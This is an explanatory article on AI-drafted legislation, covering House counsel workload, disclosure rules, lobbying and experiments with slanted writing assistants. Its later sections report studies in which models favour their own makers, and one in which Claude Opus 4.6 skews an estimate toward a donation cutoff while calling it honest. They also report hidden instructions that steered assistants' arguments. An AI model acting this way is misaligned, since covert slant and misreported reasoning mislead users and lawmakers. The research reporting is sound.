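Politico interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. One, who had advised it on technology, said that fixing an AI-drafted bill takes the office longer than writing it from scratch. This is one anonymous person's judgment, and nobody has published timings. Burke's testimony in March 2026 was more cautious. He wrote that the office was "bracing for AI to expand our workload" in the near term, and that text from outside, whether a human or a computer wrote it, often takes significantly longer to review and revise.

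The claim is plausible because of how attorneys draft bills. An attorney who starts from an idea asks the member what the bill should do and writes only the provisions that follow from the answers, while one who starts from 20 finished pages has to work out which details anyone wanted. If the renters' bill leaves out people who rent a plot for a mobile home, the member may have intended that, or the chatbot may have copied the exclusion from an old statute. The attorney has to ask the staffer, who may not know.

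A lobbyist's draft creates the same work, but someone can call the lobbyist and find out why a clause is there. A chatbot will also give a reason, but it may not be the member's. Better models will make fewer errors in citations and definitions, but this problem will remain as long as people ask them for text before deciding on the policy.

Counsel has had little help from the same technology. Charlotte Lee of the software company Granicus, who helped design the Comparative Print Suite, told Politico that barring counsel from commercial AI tools while members and interest groups use them is "a complete incongruency." But the office has organized a group of staff to evaluate Microsoft's Copilot, with legal research as one possible use.

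### A simple queue

Small increases in work can cause long delays in an office that is already busy. The simplest model of a queue assumes that requests arrive at random, that the time each one takes also varies at random, and that the office handles them one at a time. If it can complete μ requests a week and receives λ, the mean time from a request's arrival to its completion is

T = 1 / (μ − λ)

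If an office can handle 100 requests a week and 80 arrive, the delay is 1/20 of a week, or two hours of a 40-hour week. If 95 arrive, the delay is 1/5 of a week, or eight hours. A 19% increase in requests therefore quadruples the delay. Real bills take far longer than this, so only the ratios matter. The delay grows so quickly because an office can't save up spare time from quiet weeks, and close to full capacity it has too few quiet weeks to clear the backlog from busy ones.

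Slower reviewing has the same effect as extra requests. Suppose 80 requests still arrive each week, but 18% of them are AI drafts that take twice as long to handle. Capacity falls from 100 requests a week to about 85, and the mean time again rises to roughly eight hours. The office's count of requests wouldn't change, so the modest 5.7% rise in the House doesn't settle whether AI drafts are a burden.

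Attorneys in the House office specialize, so requests wait in several small queues instead of one large one. Two separate teams that can each complete 50 requests a week and each receive 40 take twice as long, on average, to finish a request as one combined team of the same total size, because one team may be overloaded while the other has time to spare. Burke has proposed a "floater team" of two or three attorneys whom the office could reassign each week to the worst backlog. But a health lawyer can't learn tax law quickly, so the gain would be smaller than the model implies.

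Some requests also go ahead of others. The Congressional Research Service's *Office of Legislative Counsel* (2014) puts House negotiators working out a final bill with the Senate first, then committees, then members who control debate time on the floor, and then individual members. Suppose 40 of the weekly requests come from the first three groups, attorneys drop other work to handle them, and all the growth comes from individual members.

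| Mean time to completion | 80 requests a week | 95 requests a week |
|---|---|---|
| No priority | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| With priority: committees and leaders | 40 minutes | 40 minutes |
| With priority: individual members | 3 hours 20 minutes | 13 hours 20 minutes |

In this example, individual members wait longer while committees and leaders are unaffected. Individual members also cause the delay, but the member who has to wait isn't necessarily the one who sent in five chatbot drafts.

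### Bills that skip legal review

The office can shorten its queue by checking less, and by spring 2025 it had set up what Burke calls its first "formatting only" track. Clients who already have bill text can ask counsel to put it into the proper form without legal review. Burke reasons that bills serve various legitimate goals and that "not all clients want full legal review." A member who introduces a bill to make a point, knowing it won't pass, may not care whether every cross-reference works.

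The track is a sensible use of scarce lawyers, and members could already introduce unchecked bills without it. The Congressional Research Service notes that no House rule requires counsel to draft bills, though most go through the office. But the track weakens Anna Paulina Luna's assurance that all House bill text comes from counsel, because even text that does may only have been formatted there. Burke does not say how many bills have taken this route.

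Most flawed bills will die in committee, and one that advances is likely to get a proper legal review, because counsel also assists committees. The greater danger is that someone copies a provision from an unreviewed bill into a large one shortly before a vote. House practice offers some protection, since the Rules Committee, which sets the terms of floor debate, tells members to seek counsel's help with the floor amendments it will consider. This also creates sudden peaks in counsel's workload. Members filed more than 1,387 amendments to one annual defense bill, and the House accepted 338.

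### Who gains when checking is scarce

Groups with allies among the leadership gain most clearly, because their bills wait least. Baumgartner and colleagues found that corporations have more such allies than citizen groups do, so a longer queue probably delays citizen groups' bills more. A delay of a week or two hardly matters for most bills in a two-year Congress, but it matters a lot for an amendment due within days.

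Groups that can pay for good lawyers have a further advantage if their text needs no review. A member can send a trade association's carefully written bill through the formatting track and lose nothing by skipping review. The tenants' group can use the same track for its chatbot draft and get its bill introduced just as fast, but with the deduction still in it. Burke's remark about outside text suggests that many professionally written drafts need fixing too, so this advantage belongs to groups whose lawyers know federal drafting well.

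If flawed text becomes law, its mistakes favor some people over others. For example, people who already pay someone to look for unintended tax breaks are the most likely to notice one.

A first-term House member gets free help from the same expert attorneys as a committee chair, though after a longer wait. This is one of the few things that make drafting more equal, and overloading the attorneys' office also weakens it. Burke reports that excessive workload has limited the sessions in which attorneys develop a bill with a member's staff and teach them how the law works. Experienced staff can manage without these sessions more easily than people in their first job. The public can't make up for the loss by going to counsel directly, since the House Office of the Legislative Counsel's *Welcome to the Office of the Legislative Counsel* refers citizens with ideas for legislation to their representative.

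The law lets counsel limit the share of the office's resources that any one member uses, if the Speaker approves. A limit could stop one member from flooding the office with chatbot drafts, but it would do little if every member sent a few more. Using this power would also give the majority party's leader a say in how much legal help members of the other party get. Nothing suggests that a Speaker has abused the power, but it mattered less when drafts took more work to produce.

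### South Dakota's central review

South Dakota has no equivalent of the formatting track. Hult reports that the Legislative Research Council's legal experts must review every proposal before it joins the session's list of bills. John McCullough, the council's head, bases the rule on the council's duty to publish the state's laws. In his view, the body that looks after the code needs to see every bill to keep the law consistent.

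A lobbyist's text and a newcomer's chatbot draft must both go through the lawyers. The requirement also leaves the council with fewer ways to handle a surge in drafts. McCullough says South Dakota has the smallest legislative staff of any state, and the session lasts at most 40 days, so a week's delay could use up about an eighth of the time a bill has to pass. If AI doubled the number of drafts, the council would have to hire more staff, make legislators wait or read less carefully. Hult's report, from just after the 2026 session, mentions no such surge.

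Most of the legislators Hult interviewed trusted the review and the votes that follow it to weed out errors. Shawn Tornow, a Republican former representative, was less sure. He had come to the capitol that March to testify against bills he considered badly written, a problem he said was older than AI. Even with central review, members still asked about the basics. When Scott Odenbach presented a property tax bill, Kent Roe asked him in committee whether he had made sure it would work within the state's tax system. Odenbach answered that he "probably should have" put it through an AI "constitutional stress test."

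Central review has the same limit as the House's. The lawyers' job is to check whether a bill works, not to judge whom it serves, so they would have no reason to object to a well-written exemption for one drone company. They also may not know where a draft came from. The council has no formal policy on generative AI, and Odenbach, who has asked Grok for first drafts of bills, told Hult he couldn't recall which bills.

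## The companies that supply the drafting models

The House bought its Copilot licenses from Microsoft, which had 63 people lobbying the federal government on AI in 2025. Tanglis and O'Grady found that only the US Chamber of Commerce had more, with 91. Meta had 55 and Amazon 48. OpenAI and Anthropic, whose chatbots congressional staff also use, belong to the Data Center Coalition, which lobbied the White House that year. Members of Congress have always had speechwriters, but The Washington Post points out that members can summon or fire a speechwriter, while chatbots come from companies that Congress is supposed to regulate.

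These companies lobby like any other industry. Their models might also influence laws by filling in details that a user leaves open, though the evidence for this is still indirect.

### The bill Anthropic circulated

On October 16, 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. Under the draft, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, according to Reuters' *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety bill to lawmakers, Politico reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. The Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge to halt the model, and no other federal agency could suspend it. Independent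 evaluators would check the models, and developers could pay the evaluators as long as the payment did not depend on the result.

Critics compared the draft with the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan had introduced in the House in July. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, argues that Anthropic's version is much weaker. Anthropic's draft sets no standards for evaluators, who could certify themselves. A judge deciding whether to block a model would have to consider the harm that blocking it would do to the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the text does not mention the harm of leaving a dangerous model available. Both bills would override state laws on the most advanced AI, but Anthropic's would also stop state legislatures and courts from suspending a model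 because of catastrophic risk.

Hashim does credit the draft with better provisions than FRONTIER's on company security and on models that escape containment. The draft's damage thresholds mirror those in California's AI laws, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026), so Anthropic did not invent them to suit itself. Within three days of publication, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, said the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it.

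Anthropic wrote a bill about its own industry and offered it to legislators, which is ordinary lobbying. Workday reportedly did the same in the states. Critics knew who had written Anthropic's text only because someone leaked it, and knowing this let them read each clause with the company's interests in mind.

### What a chatbot decides in a short bill

Suppose a tenants' group asks a chatbot to "write a state bill that makes landlords tell applicants when AI has rejected them." The request specifies the bill's aim but very little else. The table shows an invented draft that would satisfy the request, with an alternative for each drafting choice.

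| Choice | In the draft | An alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Covers software that rejects people "without human review" | Covers software that plays a significant part in a rejection |
| Threshold | Landlords with more than 50 apartments | All landlords |
| Exemption | Landlords who relied on the software maker's assurances | None |
| Enforcement | Only the attorney general, after giving the landlord 60 days to fix the problem | Rejected applicants can also sue |
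| Precedent | Follows one state's law | Follows a stricter law from another state |
| Omission | No duties for the software's maker | The maker must test for discrimination |

All of these choices are defensible, and a cautious human drafter might make the same ones, but together they remove most of the bill's effect. A landlord could avoid it by having an employee click "confirm" on every rejection, and a tenant who never received a notice could not sue.

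The draft puts no duties on the maker of the landlord's software. The company behind the chatbot has the most at stake in this omission, because the software may run on one of its models. The omission is also the hardest choice to notice. A tenant might question the figure of 50 apartments, but would see nothing in the draft to suggest that duties on the software's maker were possible.

The existing law that a chatbot finds may matter just as much. If Monique Priestley's chatbot search had found a weaker law than California's, she might have introduced a weaker bill in Vermont without realizing it.

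Some of the suppliers' defaults are easy to see. Microsoft designed Copilot to refuse requests to criticize a party or politician, and a staffer who gets a refusal can write the criticism without Copilot. But when a model drafts a definition that favors landlords, nothing alerts the staffer.

### Experiments with opinionated writing assistants

In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (2023), Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues asked 1,506 Americans to write a short post on whether social media is good for society. A third wrote alone. The others had an assistant that suggested the next words as they typed. It ran on OpenAI's GPT-3, with hidden instructions to argue for one side.

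People whose assistant favored social media were twice as likely as those writing alone to argue that social media was good for society. An assistant critical of social media had an equally large effect in the other direction. In a survey afterward, 45% of those with the favorable assistant said social media was good for society, compared with 35% of those who had written alone. Few people noticed the slant. When the assistant agreed with them, 10% called its suggestions unbalanced, and 30% did when it did not.

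This study is quite far from bill drafting. The researchers deliberately made the slant strong, the participants were paid volunteers who wrote roughly five sentences, and the model is long obsolete.

*Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users' Attitudes on Societal Issues*, a follow-up study published in March 2026, had 2,582 participants and used subjects closer to legislation, such as the death penalty and voting by felons. According to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues*, people who wrote with a biased assistant moved almost half a point on a five-point scale toward its position, even if they accepted none of its suggestions. Reading the same suggestions as ordinary text had a weaker effect. Warning people about the bias did not help. This surprised the lead author, Sterling Williams-Ceci, who notes in Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts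 Human Opinions* that warnings can protect people against ordinary misinformation.

These experiments measured opinions on questions people had heard of. A slanted draft may have more influence on details that hardly anyone has a view on, such as how many days a landlord should get to fix a violation, but neither study tested this.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) describes a mechanism that applies more directly to bills. Its participants accepted only ideas they agreed with, but they could judge only the ideas the assistant showed them. Similarly, the tenants' group might agree with every line of its draft without considering the right to sue, which it might have wanted if anyone had mentioned it.

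### Slant in current models

Researchers had deliberately biased the assistants in those experiments, but ordinary models have leanings too. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) had models vote on 1,221 measures from past Congresses as if they were House members. Their votes placed them across nearly the whole range between the two parties, so it may matter which chatbot a staffer uses. But a model's vote on a finished bill reveals little about which definitions it would have written.

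In *Advising or Convincing?*, Amazon researchers Pradhan, Fore and colleagues (2026) tested how much a model's own position affects its answers. They asked six models 220 contested questions, 50 of them on public policy. Each model first had to pick a side. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it to argue for an assigned side or to help a user who leaned one way think the question through.

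All six models argued almost as strongly as they could for either side, and the side they had picked had almost no visible effect on their arguments. They differed much more when helping users think about public policy. GPT-5.6 Terra and two others mostly followed the user's lean, Grok 4.6 pushed its own side harder, and Claude Sonnet 5 and Muse Glimmer reached no verdict in about 88% of their replies. Across all subjects, 85% of the replies that criticized the user's position did not disclose that the model had its own view.

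This is fairly reassuring for a staffer who specifies every term of a bill, because that task resembles arguing for an assigned side. But the tenants' group specified almost nothing, and the experiment did not cover details the user has no opinion about.

*Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) compared models' reasoning with the official justifications for Romanian law proposals. It found that plausible but unfounded reasoning was a bigger problem than ideology. The models did well on proposals that followed a familiar template but struggled with politically unusual ones. If the same is true of bill text, a group that wants a law many states already have will get better help than one with a new idea.

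### Do models protect their makers?

In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) come fairly close to testing how models would handle AI regulation. They gave 21 models from seven companies 206 negative news stories about those companies, using 25 prompts. One prompt asked whether the story was a reason to regulate the company more. Other models scored how favorable the answers were.

Finke and Casper estimated how much more favorably each company's models treated their own maker, after adjusting for how favorable each model was to companies in general and how bad each story was. On a scale where 1 would mean complete partiality, xAI's models scored 0.15, DeepSeek's 0.08, Anthropic's 0.05 and OpenAI's 0.04. Finke and Casper detected no favoritism in models from Alibaba, Meta or Google.

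In one of the most biased answers, a DeepSeek model responded to an article about OpenAI accusing DeepSeek of improperly harvesting its data. The model wrote that the accusation did not justify more regulation, which should follow "evidence, not competitive panic." At all four companies whose models showed measurable bias, the newest model showed the least. Newer models may actually be less biased, or they may be better at detecting a test.

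Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026), in *Value Leakage*, got a different result for OpenAI. In their test, a user mentioned a possible investment in an AI company and asked how likely the AI bubble was to pop. Claude models gave a lower probability when the company was Anthropic than when it was OpenAI. GPT models showed no bias, and Gemini 3.1 Pro leaned slightly against Google. The researchers developed their tests mainly on Claude and warn against using them to rank models. Together, the two studies suggest that favoritism depends a lot on the task, so neither can predict how a model would write a liability clause.

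Another of Betley and colleagues' tests has some bearing on how models might set thresholds in laws. They asked models how many spots all living giraffes have, and added that an estimate on one side of a given number would send money to a good cause. In one example, Claude Opus 4.6 lowered its estimate from 54 million to 36 million, just under the 40 million cutoff for the donation. Its reasoning repeatedly described the estimate as honest. The number of apartments at which a law should start to apply is just as hard to check, and a model could give respectable reasons for 20 or for 50.

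Priestley has wondered whether chatbots would answer honestly about the dangers of AI. She told McQue that when she asked chatbots about this, she was surprised that their answers included evidence that AI is risky. The answers could still have had small biases, which one user would be unlikely to notice.

Researchers could test drafting directly without much difficulty. They could ask each company's models to draft many bills on AI and matching bills on another industry, then count how often each model chose the lighter rule. Comparing the two sets would distinguish favoritism toward AI companies from a general preference for light regulation.

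### Deliberate steering and unintended slant

No public evidence suggests that any company has tuned a model to write laws in its favor. Doing so would be technically easy, since Jakesch and colleagues made GPT-3 take sides with a few hidden sentences. There is also a precedent outside legislation. Finke and Casper cite a statement by xAI's head of engineering that someone had changed Grok's standing instructions to exclude sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation.

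However, a company that can send its own draft bill to Congress has less need to make its chatbot secretly favor its interests, and it could lose government customers if anyone found out that it had.

Unintended slant seems more likely. Finke and Casper suggest that a company might train a model on writing by its employees, who probably write favorably about the company. A more mundane source of slant in bills is the old laws that chatbots draw on. If most of those laws let only the attorney general enforce them, the tenants' bill may do the same, even if the chatbot's maker has no interest in housing.

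### Comparing models, editing drafts and knowing the source

One reply to these worries is that users can compare several models. Finke and Casper recommend that journalists and researchers use systems from more than one company. Comparing drafts also shows users where they have a decision to make, for example when ChatGPT's draft for the tenants' group lets tenants sue and Claude's does not.

Small slants are harder to detect. Suppose one company's model picks the lighter rule 60% of the time and a rival's picks it 50% of the time. In a bill with five such choices, the expected difference is only half a choice. Telling the two models apart reliably would take about 390 independent choices from each, or nearly 80 bills per model.

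Comparing models also fails if they all lean the same way. In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) had 1,501 British adults write about political issues with Claude, DeepSeek or ChatGPT. All three made writers seem more confident and more extreme, and no two had significant effects in opposite directions on any measure. AI companies may also share an interest in laws that put duties on AI users instead of AI makers.

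Röttger and colleagues also provide evidence on the objection that people edit AI drafts. They asked participants to change the AI's paragraph until it reflected their own opinion, but participants edited it only 23% of the time, and most of their edits were minor. Most participants did not want AI to make their views seem more extreme, but warning them that it might do so had no reliable effect on how often they edited.

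Legislative staff have more at stake than these volunteers, and many more people handle a bill. But legislative counsel would probably leave in a 60-day grace period for landlords, because it is legally sound.

The last reply is that a lobbyist's draft is openly partial, so a legislator knows to be careful with it, whereas chatbot users may take a draft to be neutral. But many legislators do not know that a bill they sponsor is a model bill. A lobbyist's draft is also partial by design, probably much more so than anything researchers have measured in an ordinary chatbot. On most subjects, a legislator who replaces a lobbyist's text with a chatbot's will probably get a less slanted bill. That is much less certain for bills about AI, because the chatbot's maker is one of the organized interests trying to influence them.

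## Disclosure rules and other remedies

Federal lobbying reports show who pays to influence Congress, but not who wrote a bill. Under the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995, a lobbying firm files a report every quarter for each client. The report lists the client, the lobbyists, the firm's income from the client to the nearest $10,000, the issues and, where practicable, the bill numbers. It also shows whether the lobbyists contacted the House, the Senate or a federal agency. Organizations with their own lobbyists report spending instead of income. Nobody has to file the text a lobbyist supplied, name the member who received it, or state whether the client wanted the bill to pass.

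Suppose a farm lobby gives a House member an amendment on drones on February 1, and the House adopts it on February 3. The lobby's report is due on April 20, eleven weeks after the vote. The report would show that the lobby spent $60,000 that quarter, partly on this bill, but not that the lobby wrote the amendment.

AI may make lobbying disclosure reports less informative. Drafting counts as lobbying if it is meant for use in contacts with officials, so its cost belongs in the reported spending. A group that replaces $20,000 of lawyers' time with a chatbot will report almost $20,000 less for the same bill.

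The law also leaves out employees who spend less than 20% of their time lobbying. An employee who works 500 hours in a quarter and spends 120 of them lobbying, including 60 on drafting, is over the limit at 24%. If a chatbot cuts the drafting to five hours and she spends the rest on other work, she falls to 13%, and her employer no longer has to list her. If she was its only lobbyist, it no longer has to register.

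State disclosure rules vary widely. In 2023, North Dakota required lobbying reports only once a year, and nine states did not make lobbyists report their pay, according to Sanders and Schneier's essay on Schneier on Security. Many states exempt public testimony from reporting. Some states do better at disclosing lobbyists' positions, which anyone can search by client in Iowa and by bill number in Massachusetts, according to the National Press Foundation. But Michael Squires, who worked on the 2019 investigation of copied bills, told journalists at a 2022 briefing by the foundation that public records rarely show a group giving a legislator a model bill.

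### Source disclosure in the states

Source disclosure rules require the public record to name the outside group that supplied a bill's text. Legislators in at least three states have proposed such rules, but none seems to have become law.

The Missouri General Assembly's *House Bill No. 1150*, from the 2014 session, was the most detailed proposal. If a legislator used a group's model bill to propose something "equivalent or substantially similar", the fiscal note for the legislator's bill, an official estimate of its cost, would have had to name the group. The legislator was to supply this information. Anyone else could have sent the committee chair a request with documents showing where the text came from, and the chair would have had ten business days to rule on it.

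The definitions left large gaps. A model bill counted only if the group had also given it to officials in another state and had voted to endorse, support or distribute it. A bill that a developer wrote for Missouri alone would not have counted. A template like Workday's probably would not have counted either, unless the company had held some kind of vote on it.

Another part of the bill covered groups such as ALEC that have legislators as members or invite them to conferences. Most groups without a lobbyist in the state would have had to register as lobbyists. Within 30 days of a conference, the groups would have had to report which Missouri legislators attended and who paid for them to attend, and provide copies of any model bills handed out. The copies could have been the most useful part of the proposal, because a search for copied text cannot match a bill to a model that has not been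 published.

Missouri's legislative offices expected the rule to add no cost. According to the Missouri Committee on Legislative Research's *Fiscal Note* (2014), the state's Ethics Commission would have needed an investigator if it found significant violations or if complaints rose sharply. The estimate therefore assumed that few people would break the rule or file complaints.

New Hampshire's House rejected a simpler version three times. It killed *HB 1207* (2014) by 268 votes to 57. A committee voted 8–0 against *HB 245* (2017), and the House killed it on a voice vote in January 2018. The committee vote against *HB 1084* (2022) was closer, at 9–6, but the House killed it too.

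These bills would have put the group's name in the bill analysis, a summary at the top of the bill, where a legislator is more likely to see it than in a fiscal note. But staff would have had to add the name only if the prime sponsor supplied it. The 2017 text "directed" members to provide the information. The 2022 text changed this to "shall disclose", but neither version set a penalty for failing to do so.

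Sponsors who failed to disclose a bill's source would not always have done so deliberately, since only half the sponsors USA TODAY interviewed knew that their bill was a model bill. Like Missouri's proposal, the New Hampshire bills let outsiders document the source and ask the committee chair to add it. This would have worked better for well-known models than for unpublished ones.

Granite State Progress, an advocacy group that campaigned for HB 245, sought to reassure legislators that the bill would not affect home-grown proposals or "model laws from other states." But this leaves an easy way around the rule, because a sponsor could copy an Arizona law that began as a model bill and truthfully call it Arizona's. The group also noted that New Hampshire already had a similar process for naming the source of bills that state departments request.

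According to the same flyer, 16 of the 30 ALEC model bills in the state's 2011–12 session became law. That rate is much higher than in the national counts, but it comes from an opponent's tally of one session.

### Wisconsin's lobbying bill and its open files

Chris Taylor, a Democratic state representative in Wisconsin, tried to bring model bills under existing lobbying law. The Wisconsin Legislature's *2017 Assembly Bill 976* (2018) would have counted distributing model legislation to a state official or legislative employee as lobbying. It would also have covered attempts to influence a model bill while a group like ALEC was still developing it. A company that lobbied Wisconsin legislators at an ALEC task force meeting might then have had to report it, even if no one had yet introduced the bill in Wisconsin.

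Taylor's bill had stronger enforcement than the others. Groups would have filed their reports with the state ethics commission. A group that broke the registration rules could have faced a civil penalty of up to $5,000 per violation, and knowingly filing a false expense statement would have been a felony, with up to six years in prison. Groups that paid for legislators' conference travel through what ALEC calls scholarships would have had 90 days to name the legislators and the donors.

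The bill did not provide a way to link a group to a particular piece of legislation. From a report that ALEC had distributed model bills, a committee could not learn that the asbestos bill in front of it was one of them. According to the Wisconsin Legislature's page *Assembly Bill 976* (2018), the bill failed on March 28, 2018, a month after its introduction, under a resolution that ended the session's unfinished business. At the time of the 2019 investigation, Taylor was still urging colleagues to sign on to such legislation.

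Wisconsin already has a different and probably more effective form of disclosure, which is to open its drafting files, the emails and notes that legislative lawyers keep while they prepare a bill. According to the Center for Public Integrity, one file showed in 2014 that business groups had helped draft a bill making it harder to sue asbestos manufacturers. In 2015 the file for the state budget showed that Governor Scott Walker's aides had asked to rewrite the state university's mission statement, although Walker had called the change a mistake.

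These two cases are the best evidence that a disclosure rule can expose a bill's origins. They don't show how often this happens, or whether the asbestos file changed any votes. But an open file has an advantage over a label, because it contains documents people wrote before anyone asked them where the text came from.

More than half the states keep these files confidential. Illinois's drafting manual also keeps confidential who requested a bill and which alternatives the drafters rejected, even after the bill is introduced. In states with open files, a legislator can hide the source of a lobbyist's text by taking it down over the phone or having a staffer retype it before sending it to counsel. A chatbot makes this easier because the staffer can use it to reword the text, leaving no trace of the original in the version counsel receives.

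### California's outside sponsors

In California, the legislator who introduces a bill is its "author", and the outside group or person who asked for it is its "sponsor". Staff analyses of a bill usually name the sponsor, so legislators and lobbyists treat outside sponsorship as normal, and groups often want the credit. Naming the sponsor is only a customary practice, however, and there is little to stop an author from leaving out a group that prefers to stay unnamed.

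A bill's sponsor also may not have written it. A tenants' group might sponsor a bill that a law professor wrote, and a landlords' association might supply an exemption halfway through the process but be listed only as a supporter. The sponsor's name is therefore much better evidence of who wanted the bill than of who wrote it.

Recording which groups sponsor bills has some value for research. Mary Kroeger's work on how common group-sponsored bills are in California would be much harder to repeat in a state that doesn't record sponsors. Nobody seems to have measured whether disclosing sponsors' names changes how legislators vote. California was among the states that enacted the fewest ALEC bills in 1995, but its politics and large legislative staff could easily explain that.

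### Legislative footprints in Europe

European rules on a "legislative footprint" require a record of outside influence on a draft, whether or not the draft began as a model bill. Since June 2024, the German federal government's rules of procedure have required the explanatory notes to a government bill to state the extent of any substantial contribution by interest representatives to its content. A separate law requires registered lobbyists to upload their main written submissions on proposed legislation to a public register run by the parliament, the Bundestag, and allows fines of up to €50,000.

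The footprint avoids the biggest gap in the Missouri and New Hampshire bills. It can cover a company that writes one paragraph for one German bill, even if the company never offered the paragraph in another country. But the ministry that took the paragraph decides whether the contribution was substantial, and an official may think a date in an exemption is trivial when it is worth millions to one company.

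The rule also covers only bills that the government writes, not amendments that members offer later in the Bundestag, so microlegislation can enter after the footprint is complete. The register helps here because a journalist can compare an amendment with what lobbyists uploaded, but only if the lobbyists uploaded the request before the vote.

Since late 2023, the member of the European Parliament who leads work on a proposal has had to attach a list of outside groups and people who gave input. Unlike Germany's footprint, this rule covers parliamentary work. But the list includes only names, not any text they supplied, so readers can't distinguish a group whose paragraph was adopted word for word from one that only had a meeting.

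The German footprint would need some adaptation for Congress, where only members can introduce bills, including those that come from the administration. Each member would have to keep the record, so hundreds of small offices with less staff would make the judgments that a few ministries make in Germany.

Sanders and Schneier propose requiring lobbyists to publish, within a few days, a short summary of what they asked policymakers to do and why they think it serves the general interest. They don't expect companies to be entirely honest about their reasons. A stronger version would also require lobbyists to publish any text they supplied, with the date and the name of the office that received it. The agencies that already collect lobbying reports could enforce this, and legislators' files could be checked against lobbyists' filings.

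Even a quickly filed disclosure would be useless if the vote came first. Sanders and Schneier also want fewer omnibus bills, which combine many subjects and have to pass by a deadline, and more time between an amendment and the vote on it. A three-day wait would give opponents a chance to read the farm lobby's amendment. But a legislature could waive the wait whenever it was in a hurry, which is when such amendments are most useful to lobbies.

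### House guidance on AI

The first AI guidance for Congress grew out of a private meeting of about 150 chiefs of staff in 2024. According to The Washington Post, current House guidance forbids staff from giving chatbots sensitive information about constituents, making deepfakes, letting AI make personnel decisions, or using it for "finalizing legislation". Staff may therefore use AI to help draft a bill, but a person has to finalize it.

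Most bills meet this condition automatically because they go through House counsel, whose lawyers are not allowed to use AI. A person therefore usually finalizes even a bill that a chatbot drafted entirely. The ban matters more for text that skips legal review, such as a last-minute amendment, but a staffer can comply there by reading the chatbot's draft and making a trivial edit, such as moving a comma.

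A staffer who breaks the House's AI rules can lose access to the tools, lose their job, or even face a fine or prison, but nobody The Post asked knew of a case in which either chamber had formally disciplined anyone. Enforcement depends mainly on staff reporting colleagues or themselves. Most of the staff interviewed said they did not know the rules, and a former senior House aide described his office's approach as "a free-for-all."

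Some offices have gone further on their own. Senator Elissa Slotkin, a Michigan Democrat, lets her staff use AI to speed up work but not to produce final products such as speeches. Staff must take training, and the office holds unannounced spot checks. The checks make the rule more credible, and the Michigan public can hold Slotkin responsible for it. But an office that prefers not to know about misuse can adopt a written policy and never check whether staff follow it.

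### The Krell amendment

Maggy Krell, a Democrat in the California Assembly, wants to amend the state constitution to prohibit AI from replacing human decision-making in lawmaking. A law made in breach of the amendment would be invalid. NPR reported on December 7, 2026 that she planned to introduce it that day. It would then need the support of two-thirds of each house (54 votes in the Assembly and 27 in the Senate) and a majority of voters. Voters could not vote on it before 2028 without a special election.

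Krell does not want to ban AI drafting. She told NPR that AI can be "incredibly helpful" for research and for comparing and summarizing laws. Her concern is about judgment, and the experiments on writing assistants partly support it, since people often leave an assistant's choices in place.

It is hard to find a law that would violate the amendment. Legislators vote on every bill, so a court could hold that humans always make the decision. If the vote isn't enough, a court needs another test. Suppose a chatbot chose the 60-day grace period in a bill on tenant screening and the sponsor read it without objecting. The sponsor might have approved of 60 days or might never have thought about it, and the text of the bill would be the same.

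Krell did not explain to NPR how anyone would determine that AI had replaced human judgment. Ryan Calo, the law professor, said such a measure needs precision about "what it is that can't be used by whom." A detector would not settle the matter, because people edit what chatbots write, and Sanders and Schneier argue that no one can recognize such mixed work from the result. In a state that enacts 1,000 laws a year, a detector with a false-alarm rate of 1% would also wrongly flag about ten human-written laws.

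The penalty could also favor rich groups. A landlords' association that lost the vote on a tenants' law could sue, claim that a chatbot had made the decisions, and demand the sponsor's drafts. The tenants' group might not be able to pay for a lawyer to defend its law. The association's own laws would be easier to defend, because it can afford to document that its lawyers considered every clause.

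A narrower amendment could require a named legislator to certify that they had read the bill and approved each policy choice in it. That would be easier to enforce and would apply equally to a lobbyist's draft. The law professor Cary Coglianese points out that AI could reduce mistakes and human prejudices in lawmaking, so a rule that discouraged legislators from using it would risk losing those benefits.

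### AI labels and source labels

A rule on AI use tells the public how someone produced a text, while source disclosure tells them who supplied it. The two can vary independently:

| How the draft was written | AI-use label | Source label |
|---|---|---|
| A trade association's lawyers wrote it by hand | No AI | The association |
| The association used a chatbot, and a staffer reworded the draft with another | AI | The association |
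| A staffer wrote it with a chatbot | AI | None |
| A staffer wrote it by hand | No AI | None |

In the second row's example, an apartment owners' association has a chatbot write a bill on software that screens tenants. The draft covers only decisions made "without human review" and gives landlords 60 days to fix violations. The association emails it to a state legislator's aide, who asks another chatbot to reword it. Legislative counsel corrects the citations, and the legislator introduces the bill.

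An AI-use label on this bill would be accurate and might prompt someone to check the citations. But a tenant would learn nothing about the association from it, because a bill that a tenants' group had written with the same chatbot would carry the same label. A source label would name the association, which would give readers a reason to look closely at the grace period, but they wouldn't learn from it that a chatbot might have invented a citation.

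Whether either label would appear depends on the rule. The House's guidance does not require a label, and counsel's work would satisfy its ban on AI finalizing legislation. The Missouri and New Hampshire bills would not apply if the association had written the text for only one state. If the association had voted on the text and sent it to other states, the sponsor would have to admit the connection. If the sponsor did not, an opponent would need the original document and would have to persuade a committee chair that the reworded bill was still "substantially similar."

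Wisconsin's open file would probably contain the aide's reworded version but not the association's email. Text matching would find little because the aide had reworded the text. A federal-style lobbying report would show, possibly months later, that the association had lobbied on the bill, along with every other group that had.

A better rule would cover the exchange of text instead of the bill's wording. The legislator would have to state whether anyone outside the legislature had supplied any text for the bill, including text that staff later rewrote, and the association would have to file what it sent. Rewording would then give little protection, because a reader could compare two dated documents instead of searching a million bills for a resemblance. Both sides could still lie, but their false accounts would have to match, and one leaked email would expose them.

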